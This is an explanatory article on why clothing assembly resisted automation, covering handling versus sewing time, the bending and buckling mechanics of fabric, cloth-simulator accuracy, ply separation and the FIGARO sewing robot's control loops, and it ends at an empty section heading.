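# Why sewing and similar handcrafts resisted automation, and what that implies for robotics forecasts

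## How a garment is sewn and which steps machines took over

Sewing joins pieces of cloth, leather or similar material with thread. Machines have formed stitches since the nineteenth century, but in clothing factories a person still works at almost every machine, picking up the cut pieces, lining up their edges and steering them under the needle. Since about 1979, engineers in the United States, Japan and Europe have tried to automate this handling too. Their mixed results make sewing a useful test case for estimating how soon robots will be able to do other manual jobs.

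### From the roll to the shirt

In *The Application of Robotics to the Assembly of Flexible Parts by Sewing*, his doctoral thesis at Leeds, Gershon (1987) divides clothing manufacture into cloth preparation, assembly, and finishing.

Preparation starts with the pattern. Someone redraws each piece of the design for every size (grading), then fits all the pieces onto the width of the fabric as tightly as possible (lay planning). A tight layout saves money because fabric makes up roughly a third to a half of a garment's cost, according to *The U.S. Textile and Apparel Industry* (1987), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. A good computer layout wastes about 8% of plain cloth, but the waste can reach 25% on patterned cloth.

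Workers then spread the fabric along a table in layers, called plies. They mark the shapes on the top ply and cut through the whole stack, so one pass of the knife produces dozens or hundreds of identical left sleeves. Each cut piece, such as a sleeve or half a collar, is called a panel. The cutters tie the stacks of panels into bundles and send them to the sewing room.

A shirt arrives for sewing as fronts, a back, a yoke for the shoulders, sleeves, cuffs and the parts of a collar. Operators sew these together one operation at a time, bundling the work again after each operation for the next station. The bundles act as a buffer, so one slow station doesn't stop the rest, but because of them a garment typically spends 2 to 20 days in the factory. The pieces start flat and become a three-dimensional object as the seams close. Pressing, inspection, labelling and packing follow.

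Most of the work is in the middle stage, assembly. It accounted for 80% of the clothing industry's workforce and 80% of the value the industry added, according to Hoffman's *Technological and Organizational Change in the Global Textile-Clothing Industry* (1989), a draft paper for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO).

### What the sewing machine mechanised

Before the sewing machine, stitching was the slow part of making a garment. A chart in *The Lady's Magazine* of July 1782 listed 20,619 stitches in a plain shirt. Seamstresses at Colonial Williamsburg, a living-history museum in Virginia, calculated that sewing them at 30 stitches a minute would take about eleven and a half hours, not counting the time to thread needles or cut and finish threads (Scott, *How Many Hand Sewn Stitches in an 18thc Man's Shirt*).

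The usual machine stitch is the lockstitch, a two-thread stitch that hand sewers did not use. The needle's eye is near its point, so the needle can carry the upper thread through the cloth without passing all the way through. As the needle starts back up, the thread slackens into a small loop under the cloth. A rotating hook catches this loop and carries it around the bobbin, the small spool that holds the lower thread, so that the lower thread runs through the loop. A lever above the cloth pulls up the slack, and the two threads lock around each other inside the fabric. Toothed bars called feed dogs then rise through slots in the plate beneath the cloth, grip the cloth against a presser foot, push it forward one stitch length, drop, and travel back.

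Several early inventors tried to copy hand sewing. John Greenough's American patent of 1842 describes pincers that pass a two-pointed needle back and forth through the material. Walter Hunt built a lockstitch machine in New York between 1832 and 1834 but never patented it, and Elias Howe patented one in 1846.

Greenough's and Howe's machines also held the work. Greenough's clamped it to a moving rack. In Howe's, the cloth hung on pins along a metal plate, which carried it past the needle. Howe's machine could sew only a straight seam, and only for the length of the plate before the operator had to stop the machine, take the cloth off the pins, move the plate back and start again.

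The machines that sold in large numbers from the 1850s did away with the holder and let the cloth lie loose on a flat table. Allen Wilson's feed, patented in 1854 and still in use with small changes, gripped the cloth for only one stitch at a time, and Isaac Singer's foot treadle left both of the operator's hands free. Loose cloth could follow a curve or turn a corner if the operator guided it. Leaving this work to the operator was a large part of what made the machine useful on real garments.

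It also fixed the division of labour between machine and operator. The feed dogs control only the small patch of cloth under the presser foot, which they move in one direction. The operator does everything else, including aligning the two edges, keeping the seam the right distance from the edge, checking whether the lower ply has crept, and deciding when to stop and pivot.

Within those limits, the sewing machine became very fast. According to Gershon, an operator can sew about 3,000 stitches a minute along a moderately curved edge, and up to 6,000 with a mechanical edge guide. At 3,000 a minute, the 20,619 stitches of the 1782 shirt would take about seven minutes. Hoffman wrote that by the late 1980s machines stitched two to three times faster than they had fifty years earlier, nearly as fast as a person could guide material under the needle.

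### Needle time and handling time

A sewing operation divides into needle time, when the machine is stitching, and handling time, when the operator picks up, aligns, turns and puts aside the cloth. Three publications from the 1980s report roughly the same split between the two.

The best documented figures come from R. Grills and S. Brown's 1975 study of productivity in sewing operations, published at the Shirley Institute, a British textile research centre. According to Gershon's summary, operators spent an average of 20% of their time sewing and 66% handling the work, which included dealing with the bundle, presenting the pieces to the machine, realigning them and setting them aside. The summary doesn't label the remaining 14%. The Office of Technology Assessment put actual sewing at less than a quarter of assembly time, and said that as much as 70 to 80% of what firms counted as sewing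 cost was really the cost of handling materials. Hoffman gave 20% needle time and 80% handling, which would match the Shirley Institute's figures if the unlabelled 14% were counted as handling.

These are averages over many operations, and the split differs between a long straight hem and a collar point, but the size of the gap between sewing and handling time matters more than the exact percentages. If the needle's share of the cycle is *n* and a new machine sews *k* times faster while handling stays the same, the cycle shrinks to 1 − *n*(1 − 1/*k*) of its old length. With *n* at 20%, doubling the sewing speed saves a tenth of the operator's time. Even instantaneous sewing would save only a fifth and raise output by at most a quarter. Halving handling time, which takes up 66% of the cycle, would save a third of the cycle and raise output by about half.

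Making sewing cheaper therefore required reducing the time workers spent handling fabric. Gershon likewise concluded that faster handling would improve his own robot more than faster sewing would.

### Four levels of automation

Machine builders knew this, and by the 1970s they offered a good deal of equipment. Gershon sorts it into four levels, following a 1978 article by F. W. Hauber of the German sewing-machine maker Pfaff. The levels differ mainly in how much handling a person still has to do.

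| Level | What the machinery does | What the operator still does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachments | One small task at or near the needle | Nearly all the handling | A thread cutter, or a guide for the cloth edge |
| Semi-automatic unit | Most of the sewing in one operation, and some simple handling | Separates the plies, matches the parts, loads the machine | A pocket setter |
| Full operational automation | The whole repeated cycle, from picking up a ply to stacking the sewn part | Loads stacks of cut parts, takes bundles away | A ply separation device joined to a semi-automatic unit |
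| Full sequential automation | Several operations in a row, with automatic transfer between them | No part of the regular work cycle | Lines that assemble collars and cuffs |

Ply separation means lifting exactly one layer off a stack without disturbing the next. An operator does it with a fingertip and hardly notices.

Attachments that help with stitching, such as needle positioners, thread cutters and photocells that detect the end of the cloth, fit neatly into the sewing machine and work well. Gershon found that attachments that help with handling, such as feeders, stackers and folding devices, were more complex, less flexible and less reliable.

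Semi-automatic sewing units predate the microcomputer. *Mechanising the Needle* (Gardner, 2019), a history of the sewing machine as a factory tool, includes an automatic unit for sewing buttonholes in sequence from Singer's 1959 catalogue and a similar one for buttons from about 1978. Most of the automatic sewing equipment on sale in the 1980s was semi-automatic. A typical unit did one operation, allowed few changes of style, and had to be adjusted by hand when the size or fabric changed. It was therefore close to hard automation, in which machinery is built for one operation on one kind of product. Some newer models let the user program the seam length or sewing sequence, a small step towards flexible automation, in which machinery can be reprogrammed for new products, sizes or materials.

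Adding a ply separation device to such a unit fully automated its operation, but its range of work stayed narrow. The lines for collars and cuffs were the most impressive, since several manufacturers had demonstrated them with different styles and sizes. But collars and cuffs are small and stiff, and larger sub-assemblies are much harder to handle. Gershon knew of no flexible system on the market for these in 1987.

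Hoffman reported that in the United States only the largest firms had electronic controls on as many as a fifth of their sewing machines, and that even there each machine still needed its own operator. In the Toyota Sewing System, each operator stood and ran four to six machines, but Gershon classes this as a matter of group working, manual skill and careful line planning, not automation. Computer-controlled overhead conveyors took over much of the carrying between stations, but at each station a person still took the pieces off their hangers, sewed them, and hung them up again.

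### The mill and the cutting room

This is surprising because other parts of the trade were easier to automate. Machines had taken over most of the work in the steps before sewing.

Open-end spinning, which emerged in the mid-1960s, removed several steps between raw fibre and yarn, and by the late 1980s it ran four or five times as fast as the older ring frames. Looms that carry the thread across on a jet of air or water, or on a small projectile, were three to ten times as productive as shuttle looms. Hoffman described a modern spinning room as "almost completely empty of people". Labour productivity in American textiles rose by about 90% between 1972 and 1987, roughly twice the rate for manufacturing as a whole.

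Cutting is the closer comparison, because the same clothing firms did it with the same cloth. When the first automatic cutting system appeared in 1968, many people doubted that the industry would buy anything so expensive. By 1987, Gershon wrote, computer-controlled cutters were common, and firms could buy systems that linked grading, lay planning, marking and cutting. The cutter drives a reciprocating blade through as many as 300 layers of cloth at up to 20 metres a minute, while a vacuum compresses the stack and holds it still. Hoffman credited these cutters with raising output by 200 to 300%, and the design software with making grading and marking four to six times faster.

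Productivity in the clothing industry as a whole rose in these years, even though the sewing room lagged. Hoffman cites a US government estimate of about 3% a year during the 1980s. By the same estimate, more than half of that growth came from automating the steps before assembly, where only a small part of the workforce worked. Gershon judged the sewing room to be a generation behind the flexible manufacturing systems of other industries.

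Machines took over the steps in which they always have hold of the material. Yarn on a spinning frame or a loom is continuous, and the machine keeps it under tension. On a cutting table, a vacuum compresses the stack of cloth so that it behaves more like a block than like fabric. After cutting, the stack becomes hundreds of separate, limp panels, and somebody has to pick each one up.

Sources from the 1980s disagree on why people still handled the cloth. Gershon and Hoffman mainly blame the cloth itself, which is limp and varies from one fabric to the next. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the sewing machine had remained substantially unchanged throughout the century, and chiefly blamed the industry's small, specialised firms and constantly changing styles and fabrics. The cutting room provides some evidence against the second explanation, because this supposedly reluctant industry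 spent an average of $250,000 on cutting systems to replace equipment worth a few thousand. But a cutting system also saves fabric, which a sewing robot does not, so the purchase was easier to justify. It remains unclear whether handling was left to people because no machine could do it or because no machine could do it cheaply enough.

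## Why cloth is hard to predict and to push

Sewing resisted automation partly because cloth is hard to move reliably. An engineer has to work out where the cloth is and how it will respond to a push or a pull, and both are difficult.

### Describing where a panel is

Six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, fix the location of every point on a rigid part such as a car door. Once a gripper holds the door firmly, the whole door moves with it.

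A sleeve has no fixed shape, so engineers usually describe it as a mesh of points with three coordinates each. *Bayesian Differentiable Physics for Cloth Digitalization* (Gong, Mao and Wang, 2024) uses 2,699 points for a disc of cloth 30 cm across, which makes 8,097 coordinates. The coordinates partly depend on each other, because woven cloth barely stretches and neighbouring points have to stay about the same distance apart. But a robot with two grippers controls only twelve numbers, which are the position and orientation of each gripper. The rest of the cloth's shape depends on gravity, stiffness, friction and how the cloth was already lying, and a camera cannot see the parts under a fold.

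### Bending

The standard test of how easily cloth bends goes back to the British textile physicist F. T. Peirce. The tester slides a strip of cloth over the edge of a platform until the drooping tip reaches a line sloping down at 41.5° from the edge. Half the overhang is the bending length, *c*. Stiff cloth reaches further before it droops that far, but so does light cloth, so the formula for stiffness has to include weight:

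*B* = *w* · *g* · *c*³

Here *B* is the bending rigidity per unit width, *w* is the mass per unit area, and *g* is gravitational acceleration. The length enters three times because a longer overhang weighs more, hangs further out from the edge, and needs a gentler curve to reach the same angle.

A light shirting might weigh 0.12 kg/m² and have a bending length of 2 cm. Its bending rigidity is then 0.12 × 9.8 × 0.02³, or about 10 µN·m (micronewton-metres). A steel sheet 1 mm thick has a rigidity of about 18 N·m, nearly two million times as much. Part of the difference is that steel is a stiffer material and the sheet is thicker. But a solid polyester film as thick as the shirting would still be several hundred times as stiff as the cloth, because the fibres in cloth slide past one another instead of bending as one piece.

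Published measurements roughly agree with the estimate for shirting. *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists ten materials and gives cotton a bending stiffness of 2,800. The printed unit, g·m²/s² per radian, would make cotton about a seventh as stiff as the steel sheet, so it is almost certainly a misprint for g·mm²/s² per radian. With that correction, cotton has a rigidity of 2.8 µN·m, a little under a third of the estimate. At the listed weight of 170 g/m², this corresponds to a bending length of 1.2 cm. Closer agreement would be a coincidence, since stiffness in the same list ranges from 100 for nylon to 20,000 for leather.

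### Pushing and pulling

If someone pushes a strip lengthwise from one end, it stays flat up to a certain load and then buckles, or bows out. For a strip of length *L* whose ends are free to turn, the buckling load per unit of width is π²*B*/*L*². A piece of the shirting 10 cm long and 10 cm wide therefore buckles at about 0.001 N, the weight of a tenth of a gram, while the piece itself weighs 1.2 g. The same size of steel sheet would carry about 1,800 N, the weight of 180 kg, before buckling.

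The formula leaves out the table, which stops the cloth from bowing downwards. The cloth's own weight resists bowing upwards, so a panel lying flat can take somewhat more force than the formula predicts. But if friction with the table exceeds about a twelfth of the cloth's weight, as it does on most surfaces, sliding the piece takes more force than it could carry unsupported. Cloth pushed from behind therefore tends to bunch up instead of moving.

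Pulling works much better. With the stretch stiffness that Hu and colleagues list for cotton, a pull of 1 N, a thousand times the buckling load, would lengthen the same piece by about 1%. Gershon listed this difference between pulling and pushing among the difficulties of controlling his sewing robot. The tension in a panel could not fall below zero, and friction with the table prevented the robot from tightening a slack panel by backing up.

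The load that buckles a piece of cloth is inversely proportional to the square of its length, so a 5 mm length of the shirting can take 400 times the load of a 10 cm length. This helps explain why a sewing machine can feed limp cloth. The feed dogs grip the cloth within a few millimetres of the needle, and the presser foot stops it from rising.

### Stretch, shear and friction

Woven cloth consists of lengthwise threads, the warp, and crosswise threads, the weft. Gershon describes three stages as a pull along either direction increases. At first, friction between the threads resists the pull. Then the threads, which pass over and under each other, straighten out, and the cloth gives easily. Finally the fibres stretch and the cloth becomes stiff again. When the pull eases, the cloth follows a different curve of length against tension, so its length depends on earlier pulls as well as the present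 tension.

A pull along the bias, the diagonal at 45° to the threads, turns the small squares between the threads into diamonds, as in a folding garden trellis. This is shear, and it takes far less force than stretching the threads. Shear also allows cloth to drape. *Fabric Bending and Drape Based on Objective Measurement* (Postle and Postle, 1992) points out that cloth can bend and shear at the same time, while paper and thin plastic film cannot. A sheet of paper creases when wrapped around a ball, but cloth can follow the curve. That is useful in a shoulder or a collar, but it also means that a pull in one place can distort the panel somewhere else. When Gershon's robot pulled on the bias, the cloth between its fingers and the presser foot sheared, and the cloth on either side buckled.

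Knitted fabric is made of loops, which lengthen long before the yarn stretches. The knits in Hu and colleagues' list have a fortieth of cotton's stretch stiffness, so the pull that lengthened the cotton piece by 1% would lengthen a knitted one by about 40%. Gershon found knits even harder to handle than woven cloth on the bias. He judged his tension control unsuitable for both, which excludes a lot of clothing, including T-shirts and most underwear.

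Sewing usually joins at least two plies, and friction determines whether they move together. When Gershon's robot pushed a two-ply panel with fingers on soft springs, the top ply moved and the bottom one stayed in place. Springs ten times as stiff solved the problem. The extra pressure probably increased friction between the plies more than friction with the table, so the fix would work only where cloth grips cloth better than it grips the tabletop.

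### Measuring fabric

The best-known system for measuring these properties is the Kawabata evaluation system, which Sueo Kawabata's team developed at Kyoto University. Its four machines measure stretch, shear, bending, compression, surface friction and surface roughness. They apply small loads, like those in ordinary handling, and record how the fabric deforms and recovers.

Laboratories have to control conditions carefully when they measure stiffness. The Indian standard, from BIS (2024), requires them to bring the cloth to equilibrium at 65% relative humidity and 27 °C first. The American equivalent, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Stiffness of Fabrics*, warns that stiffness may change in storage, that its procedures suit woven fabrics better than knits, and that the cantilever test does not work for very limp fabrics or for those that curl at a cut edge. Limp and curling fabrics are also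 among the hardest to handle.

Predicting how a fabric bends also needs more than one stiffness value. *Learnable Persistent Wrinkle Formation in Cloth Simulation* (2026) tests two bending models against measured compression curves. The model with separate stiffness values for warp and weft had an average error about a fifth lower than the model with a single value.

### How well simulators predict real cloth

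A cloth simulator combines such properties with the laws of motion to calculate where each point of the mesh will go next. In 2025, Hu and colleagues tested several simulators by having a two-armed robot fold, lift and fling real garments in front of a depth camera, then repeating the movements in simulation. The table shows the average distance from a point on the real garment to the nearest point on the simulated one. In the first three rows, the simulation moves the gripped points of the cloth directly, and in the last two it also simulates the robot's grip.

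| Movement | Team's own simulator | Isaac Sim | PyBullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 2.0 cm | 4.3 cm | 3.7 cm |
| Lift | 2.4 cm | 4.0 cm | 3.9 cm |
| Fling | 4.1 cm | 6.1 cm | 6.4 cm |
| Fold, with simulated grip | 2.0 cm | 4.2 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Lift, with simulated grip | 4.1 cm | 13.4 cm | 19.9 cm |

This measure is lenient because the nearest simulated point need not be the right one, so a sleeve lying where the body of the shirt should be can still score well. Even with the best simulator, the worst-placed point on a T-shirt was about 5 cm off after folding and 12 cm off in flinging. Gershon counted a simulated seam as good only until it strayed by 1 mm. Errors would be smaller for a small panel lying flat at the needle than for a whole garment in the air, but getting from 2 cm to 1 mm would take a twentyfold reduction.

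Better fabric data alone does not make simulated cloth match real cloth. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three simulators measured fabric stiffness, left the other settings at their defaults, and compared the results with motion-capture recordings of real cloth. They repeated each real experiment 20 times and expressed a simulator's error as a multiple of the typical difference between one real trial and the average. For satin, the best simulator scored 0.73 on stretching, which is within the variation between real trials. The best score was 7.9 on cloth sagging under its own weight and 8.5 on flinging, where the worst simulator scored 128.

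Simulators also make errors when a robot grips cloth. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a two-armed grasp that works on a real T-shirt and replayed it 45 times in each of four simulators. In Isaac Sim, the robot never held the shirt. In two others, it held the shirt in most or all of the trials but never let go, because the simulated fingers had sunk into the cloth. The robot picked up, held and released the shirt every time only with the team's own contact model.

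The team then trained a robot control model on demonstrations from this simulator alone and tried it on a real robot. It lifted a silk cloth in 98% of simulated attempts and 70% of real ones, and flattened a T-shirt in 82% of simulated attempts and 55% of real ones. Folding a T-shirt was the hardest task, and its success rates were almost the same, at 36% in simulation and 35% on the real robot. The simulator was thus a better guide to which tasks were hard than to how often the robot would succeed.

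### Whether better fabric mechanics would have been enough

In the editorial *Garment automation and robotics; garment manufacturing knocks at Europe's door*, the textile engineer George Stylios (2012) blamed much of the slow progress of sewing automation on neglect of these mechanics. He wrote that the large Japanese, American and European programmes of the previous thirty years had not effectively treated fabric as a non-linear, non-uniform material with mechanics of its own. He called the poorly understood interaction between fabric and machine "a fundamental stumbling block" and hoped that new measuring systems and numerical models would help to remove it.

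Gershon's experience supports part of this. His robot could sew woven cloth along the threads, where the material is stiffest, but had trouble sewing diagonally to them (on the bias) and sewing knits. He called the fabric's mechanical properties the most troublesome part of the control problem.

But he had first tried to analyse a model of seam control that included fabric properties and table friction, and gave up because it needed too many simplifying assumptions. He then designed the controller with a simulation that treated the panel as stiff, and relied on closed-loop control, in which the robot measures the result and corrects it while sewing. This was one university project, not one of the programmes Stylios listed, but it shows that an engineer in the 1980s could take fabric mechanics seriously and still find them unusable for prediction.

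Cloth is also hard to predict because pieces of the same type differ. Gong and colleagues cut 12 discs from each of five types of cloth and draped them over a support 18 cm wide, so that a 6 cm rim hung free. They fitted a simulator to one disc of each type and tested it on the other 11. When the simulator used one stiffness for the whole disc, its largest error on a disc averaged 3.4 cm. Letting the stiffness vary across the disc reduced this only to 3.3 cm, because the pattern of stiff and soft patches differs from disc to disc.

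A third model, which learned a range of plausible stiffnesses, reached 2.2 cm, but Gong and colleagues got that figure by running 1,000 random draws and keeping the one closest to the real disc. Nobody could pick that draw without first seeing how the disc fell. They fitted all three models to photographs of the cloth's outline, so measuring stiffness directly might do better. But some of the variation comes from chance in how the folds form, and knowing the average stiffness more precisely would not remove it.

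Researchers can also estimate stiffness from how a particular piece of cloth moves. Ru, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Real-to-Sim Approaches Capture Dynamic Fabric Behavior for Robotic Fabric Manipulation?*, tried four methods on five fabrics, then tested the estimates on movements not used for fitting. Accuracy depended heavily on both the method and the simulator. Their own method did best on slow movements and was weaker on fast ones. A stiffness value that works well in one simulator may therefore partly compensate for that simulator's errors.

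How much this matters depends on the job. In *FabricBench*, halving or doubling the simulated cloth's stiffness and weight made little difference to folding, or to picking cloth up and placing it. But the standard for folding was loose. A T-shirt could pass with an outline up to 60% of its original width and 65% of its original length. In a seam, the edges of two particular panels must line up to within about a millimetre, and knowing the fabric's average properties isn't enough to guarantee that. The machine has to measure each panel as it sews, or clamp or temporarily stiffen the cloth to limit how much it moves on its own.

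## Picking up one layer and guiding it under the needle

Before a machine can measure or clamp a panel, it has to take one off the stack. Then it has to locate the panel, line it up with the one it will be sewn to, and guide it as the needle runs. Engineers have built working devices for each of these steps, but few machines do all of them without help.

### Lifting one ply

The hard part of picking up one ply of cloth is leaving the second ply behind. Lifting the cloth takes almost no force. The light shirting described earlier weighs 0.12 kg/m², so a pressure difference of 1.2 Pa, less than an eighty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, would hold it up.

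Suppose a gripper lifts the whole top ply at once. The second ply clings to the top one with a force *A*₁ and to the third with a force *A*₂, and the gripper may also pull on it directly with a force *F*. If *W* is the weight of one ply, the second ply stays down only if

*F* + *A*₁ < *W* + *A*₂

Because the plies are nominally identical, the second ply clings about as strongly to the top ply as to the one below it, and little more than its own weight keeps it in place when the top ply is lifted. A 10 cm square of shirting weighs only 1.2 grams, so static charge, or fibres that the knife has tangled along the cut edge, can be enough to bring the second ply up too. Many devices therefore peel the top ply from an edge or slide it sideways instead of lifting it straight up.

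| Method | How it takes hold | What tends to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pins | Fine points enter the top ply at an angle, to a set depth | Thin cloth, where the points reach the second ply, and delicate cloth that snags |
| Roller | A rubbery surface drags the top ply across the one below | Brushed or hairy cloth, whose plies grip each other |
| Brush | Bristles catch the surface fibres | Smooth or coated cloth |
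| Suction | Air pressure pushes the cloth against an opening | Porous cloth, because air flows through the top ply and lifts the second one too |
| Adhesive | A sticky surface bonds to the top ply | Cloth that sheds lint, which soon covers the adhesive |
| Electroadhesion | Electrodes at high voltage attract the charges they induce in the cloth | Heavy or rough cloth, and changes in humidity |

A device that picks up a single layer of one fabric may need resetting for the next. *Automated Straight-line Sewing of Stretchable Fabrics with Different Lengths* (Jin, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that sewed three fabrics, which were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 mm thick. A pin pushed 0.8 mm into a stack of either thicker fabric would catch one ply, but in the thinnest it would catch two.

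A roller that presses down with force *N* can drag the top ply with a force of up to *μ*ᵣ*N*, where *μ*ᵣ is the coefficient of friction between roller and cloth. The ply underneath resists with a force of up to *μ*ᶜ*N*, where *μ*ᶜ is the coefficient between cloth and cloth. The top ply slides only if *μ*ᵣ is greater than *μ*ᶜ, and pressing harder doesn't help because both forces are proportional to *N*. At the needle, by contrast, the two plies must not slide over each other while they are being sewn together.

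Gershon's department at Leeds built a ply separation device with two gripping heads and a motor that set the distance between them. He described it as very reliable and suitable for different shapes, sizes and fabrics. But even a small failure rate matters in a factory. A station that picks up a ply every 20 seconds and fails once in 200 attempts would need attention about once an hour.

Later devices still have a limited range. In *Robotic Fabric Alignment System for Sewing Using Global Local Weighted ICP*, Dong, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) review a pin gripper that works only on flat, simple shapes, and a small brush gripper for stacked cotton and woven fabrics. Their own robot holds one edge of the panel with suction while a roller winds up the rest, so the cloth never hangs loose. But in their experiments the two panels started side by side on a table, so the robot did not have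 to take one from a stack.

### Finding the panel and lining it up

Gershon's robot, FIGARO, found the cloth by moving two photocells across the table until they detected an edge. It followed the cloth to its end and turned until both photocells lay along the top edge. Then it put its fingers down near the corner and slid the panel to the needle.

This placed the panel to within about 3 mm. Cameras next to the needle measured the remaining error, and the robot nudged the cloth until the error was below 0.5 mm. The whole procedure took 20 to 30 seconds.

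An overhead camera can replace the search with a single picture, but a computer then has to work out the panel's position and angle. Dong and colleagues do this by matching two sets of points. One set comes from the digital pattern and marks the panel's edge and its sewing line, where the seam should run. The other comes from the camera image. The computer looks for the rotation *R* and shift *t* that lay the pattern on top of the image.

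It doesn't know which points belong together, so it begins with a guess and improves it:

1. It pairs each pattern point *p*ᵢ with the nearest image point *q*ᵢ.
2. It calculates the rotation and shift that make Σ *w*ᵢ |*R* *p*ᵢ + *t* − *q*ᵢ|² as small as possible, where *w*ᵢ is the weight given to each pair.
3. It moves the pattern accordingly, pairs the points again, and repeats until the error stops falling.

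This procedure, called iterative closest point, ordinarily gives all pairs the same weight. That causes trouble once the robot is holding the panel, because the roller hides part of the cloth and pattern points from the hidden part are paired with unrelated image points.

The version by Dong and colleagues gives more weight to pairs that fit well, and weights the edge and the sewing line separately. It also discards the edge points that fit worst, keeping 95% of all edge points when the panel is in full view but only 35% when the roller hides part of it.

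The table shows the average error in the position of a collar's sewing line. The middle row is for the best earlier method the team tested.

| Method | Collar in full view | Collar partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matching | 3.9 mm | 111.3 mm |
| Best earlier method | 2.0 mm | 3.1 mm |
| Separate weights for edge and sewing line | 2.0 mm | 1.5 mm |

The new method needed 1.3 seconds in full view and 2.7 seconds when part of the collar was hidden. The robot then dragged the upper collar panel over the lower one. Across ten trials, the final alignment error averaged 1.3 mm, with a spread of about 0.5 mm, which is close to the accuracy required for a seam. The cloth was a plain polyester with a bending stiffness of 3.1 µN·m, about as limp as the cotton in the garment simulations described earlier, so a stiff material does not explain the result.

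But the conditions were favourable in other ways. The panels lay flat without wrinkles, and adhesive tape held the lower one to the table instead of the suction tables used in factories. The matching also treats a panel as rigid. If a 30 cm panel stretches by 1%, it is 3 mm too long, and even the best rotation and shift leaves an error of about 1.5 mm at each end.

Dong and colleagues use the sewing line because cut edges are unreliable, as plies shift under the knife and cloth shrinks and frays. But their software estimates the sewing line by shrinking the outline of the panel inwards, so a panel cut 2 mm too wide would have its sewing line in the wrong place too. The method can't fully correct for that unless someone marks the line on the cloth.

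### Two control loops at the needle

Once sewing starts, the feed dogs pull the cloth forward. A robot holding the far end has to move forward at the same speed and turn the cloth so the seam stays a constant distance from the edge. Gershon gave each task its own control loop.

FIGARO consisted of a PUMA 560 robot arm, an ordinary lockstitch machine and an IBM AT personal computer. The arm's two rubber-tipped fingers held the cloth down on a polished steel table.

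Gershon first tried to match the speed of the cloth without measuring its tension. A sensor on the sewing machine's shaft tracked the stitches, and the computer multiplied their number by the stitch length to estimate how far the cloth had moved. This worked on straight seams once he adjusted the stitch length by hand for the fabric and speed. It failed on curved seams because the feed dogs slipped on the cloth by unpredictable amounts. The cloth became too tight when the robot fell behind, and went slack and buckled when the robot got ahead.

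He therefore built a tension sensor into one of the fingers. When the cloth pulled on the fingertip, it bent two thin aluminium beams, and strain gauges turned the bending into an electrical signal. At each update the robot moved forward by

Δ*x* = *s* + *K*₁*e* + *K*₂Σ*e*

Here *s* is the distance estimated from the stitch count, *e* is the tension error (measured minus desired), and Σ*e* is the sum of the errors so far. The constants *K*₁ and *K*₂ determine how strongly the robot reacts. The *K*₁ term corrects the current error, and the *K*₂ term removes small errors that would otherwise persist.

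With this loop, FIGARO could sew good straight seams at up to 5,000 stitches a minute in fabrics that do not pucker easily. Friction set a lower limit on the tension it could control. The right pull on a fingertip 2 cm wide was between 0.5 and 2 N, but friction between the cloth and the table under the finger was about 0.5 N. Gershon estimated that knits and bias-cut cloth might need a pull of only 0.02 to 0.1 N. To control such small pulls, he suggested floating the cloth on air or holding its end above the table.

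The seam-width loop used two small cameras, each with only 32 by 30 pixels, mounted on the sewing machine 30 mm apart. One measured the distance from the needle to the edge of the cloth. The other looked at the edge further ahead, and comparing the two gave the angle *α* between the edge and the direction of sewing. The robot then turned the cloth around the needle by

*δ* = *K*₃*E* + *K*₄*α*

where *E* is the error in seam width. The angle is needed because a robot holding the far end of the cloth can't push it sideways at the needle. It can only turn the cloth and wait for the feed dogs to bring the seam back to the right width. A driver returning to the middle of a lane has the same problem: someone who looks only at the distance from the middle will arrive there with the car still pointing across the road. In simulation, a system with one camera was unstable.

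Delay was the main limit on speed. The robot accepted a new command every 28 milliseconds, and the computer needed about two of these cycles to calculate each command. The cameras added more delay, because they often took several attempts to deliver a fresh picture. In total, the robot took between 140 and 224 milliseconds to respond to a camera image. At a sewing speed of 100 mm a second, the needle sewed another 14 to 22 mm in that time.

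A robot that reacts strongly to old information overcorrects, so Gershon had to make FIGARO react gently. The best settings for the real robot were about a twentieth of those in his simulation. The robot and the simulation applied corrections differently, which accounted for a factor of about five. He attributed the rest partly to buckling and noisy pictures, which the simulation left out, and partly to delays that could exceed the simulated 140 milliseconds. Limiting the robot's speed also made it much more stable.

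In a sample run in January 1987, FIGARO sewed a seam 483 mm long at 92 mm a second. The standard deviation of the seam width was 0.37 mm, and the largest error was 0.91 mm. These figures come from the cameras that guided the cloth, so they would not show an error in the cameras' calibration. The robot could sew accurately at up to 150 mm a second along gentle curves and 100 mm a second along moderate ones, such as those on trouser and skirt panels.

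For tighter curves, the robot put one finger beside the needle, as a human operator does with a hand. This let it sew a jacket sleeve's shoulder curve with a radius of 85 mm. But in this position it could no longer measure tension, and it had to move its fingers after sewing at most 300 mm.

Turning the cloth by 90° to start on the next side was harder still. The arm was not accurate enough to follow a circle around the needle, and its errors buckled the cloth. Gershon had the robot slacken the cloth, turn it, and then stroke it flat with one finger. FIGARO sewed three sides of an irregular panel this way to make a bag.

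FIGARO spent most of its time handling cloth. Sewing the 483 mm seam took about 5 seconds, while setting up a panel took 20 to 30 seconds. Sewing therefore took up about 15 to 20% of the total, and the share would be lower if the time to turn the cloth or take it away were included. Human operators in the Shirley Institute's study spent a similar share of their time sewing, 20%.

### A trial without feedback

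Gershon also describes an experiment at Clemson University, where Torgerson and Paul used the same model of robot arm but gave it no feedback while it moved. An overhead camera photographed a piece of heavy denim. The computer calculated a path 12 mm inside the edge, and the arm moved the denim along this path under a pointer that stood in for the needle. The pointer's line was off by 3 to 5 mm on average.

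Torgerson and Paul blamed the resolution of their camera. Gershon, who had struggled with the same arm, thought the arm's poor accuracy was the more likely cause. A camera at the needle would have helped in either case, because closed-loop control corrects an error whatever its source.

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average deviation and the other comes from a single run. But Clemson's task was easier, because denim is one of the stiffest fabrics in clothing and there were no feed dogs to pull at it. FIGARO worked with a real sewing machine and still stayed within 1 mm in its sample run.

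A machine can keep cloth on its path without feedback. The sleeve machine of the American (TC)² programme, described in a later section, also planned its seam from a picture taken beforehand, but it pressed the cloth between belts to stop it from moving.

### Separate control of each ply

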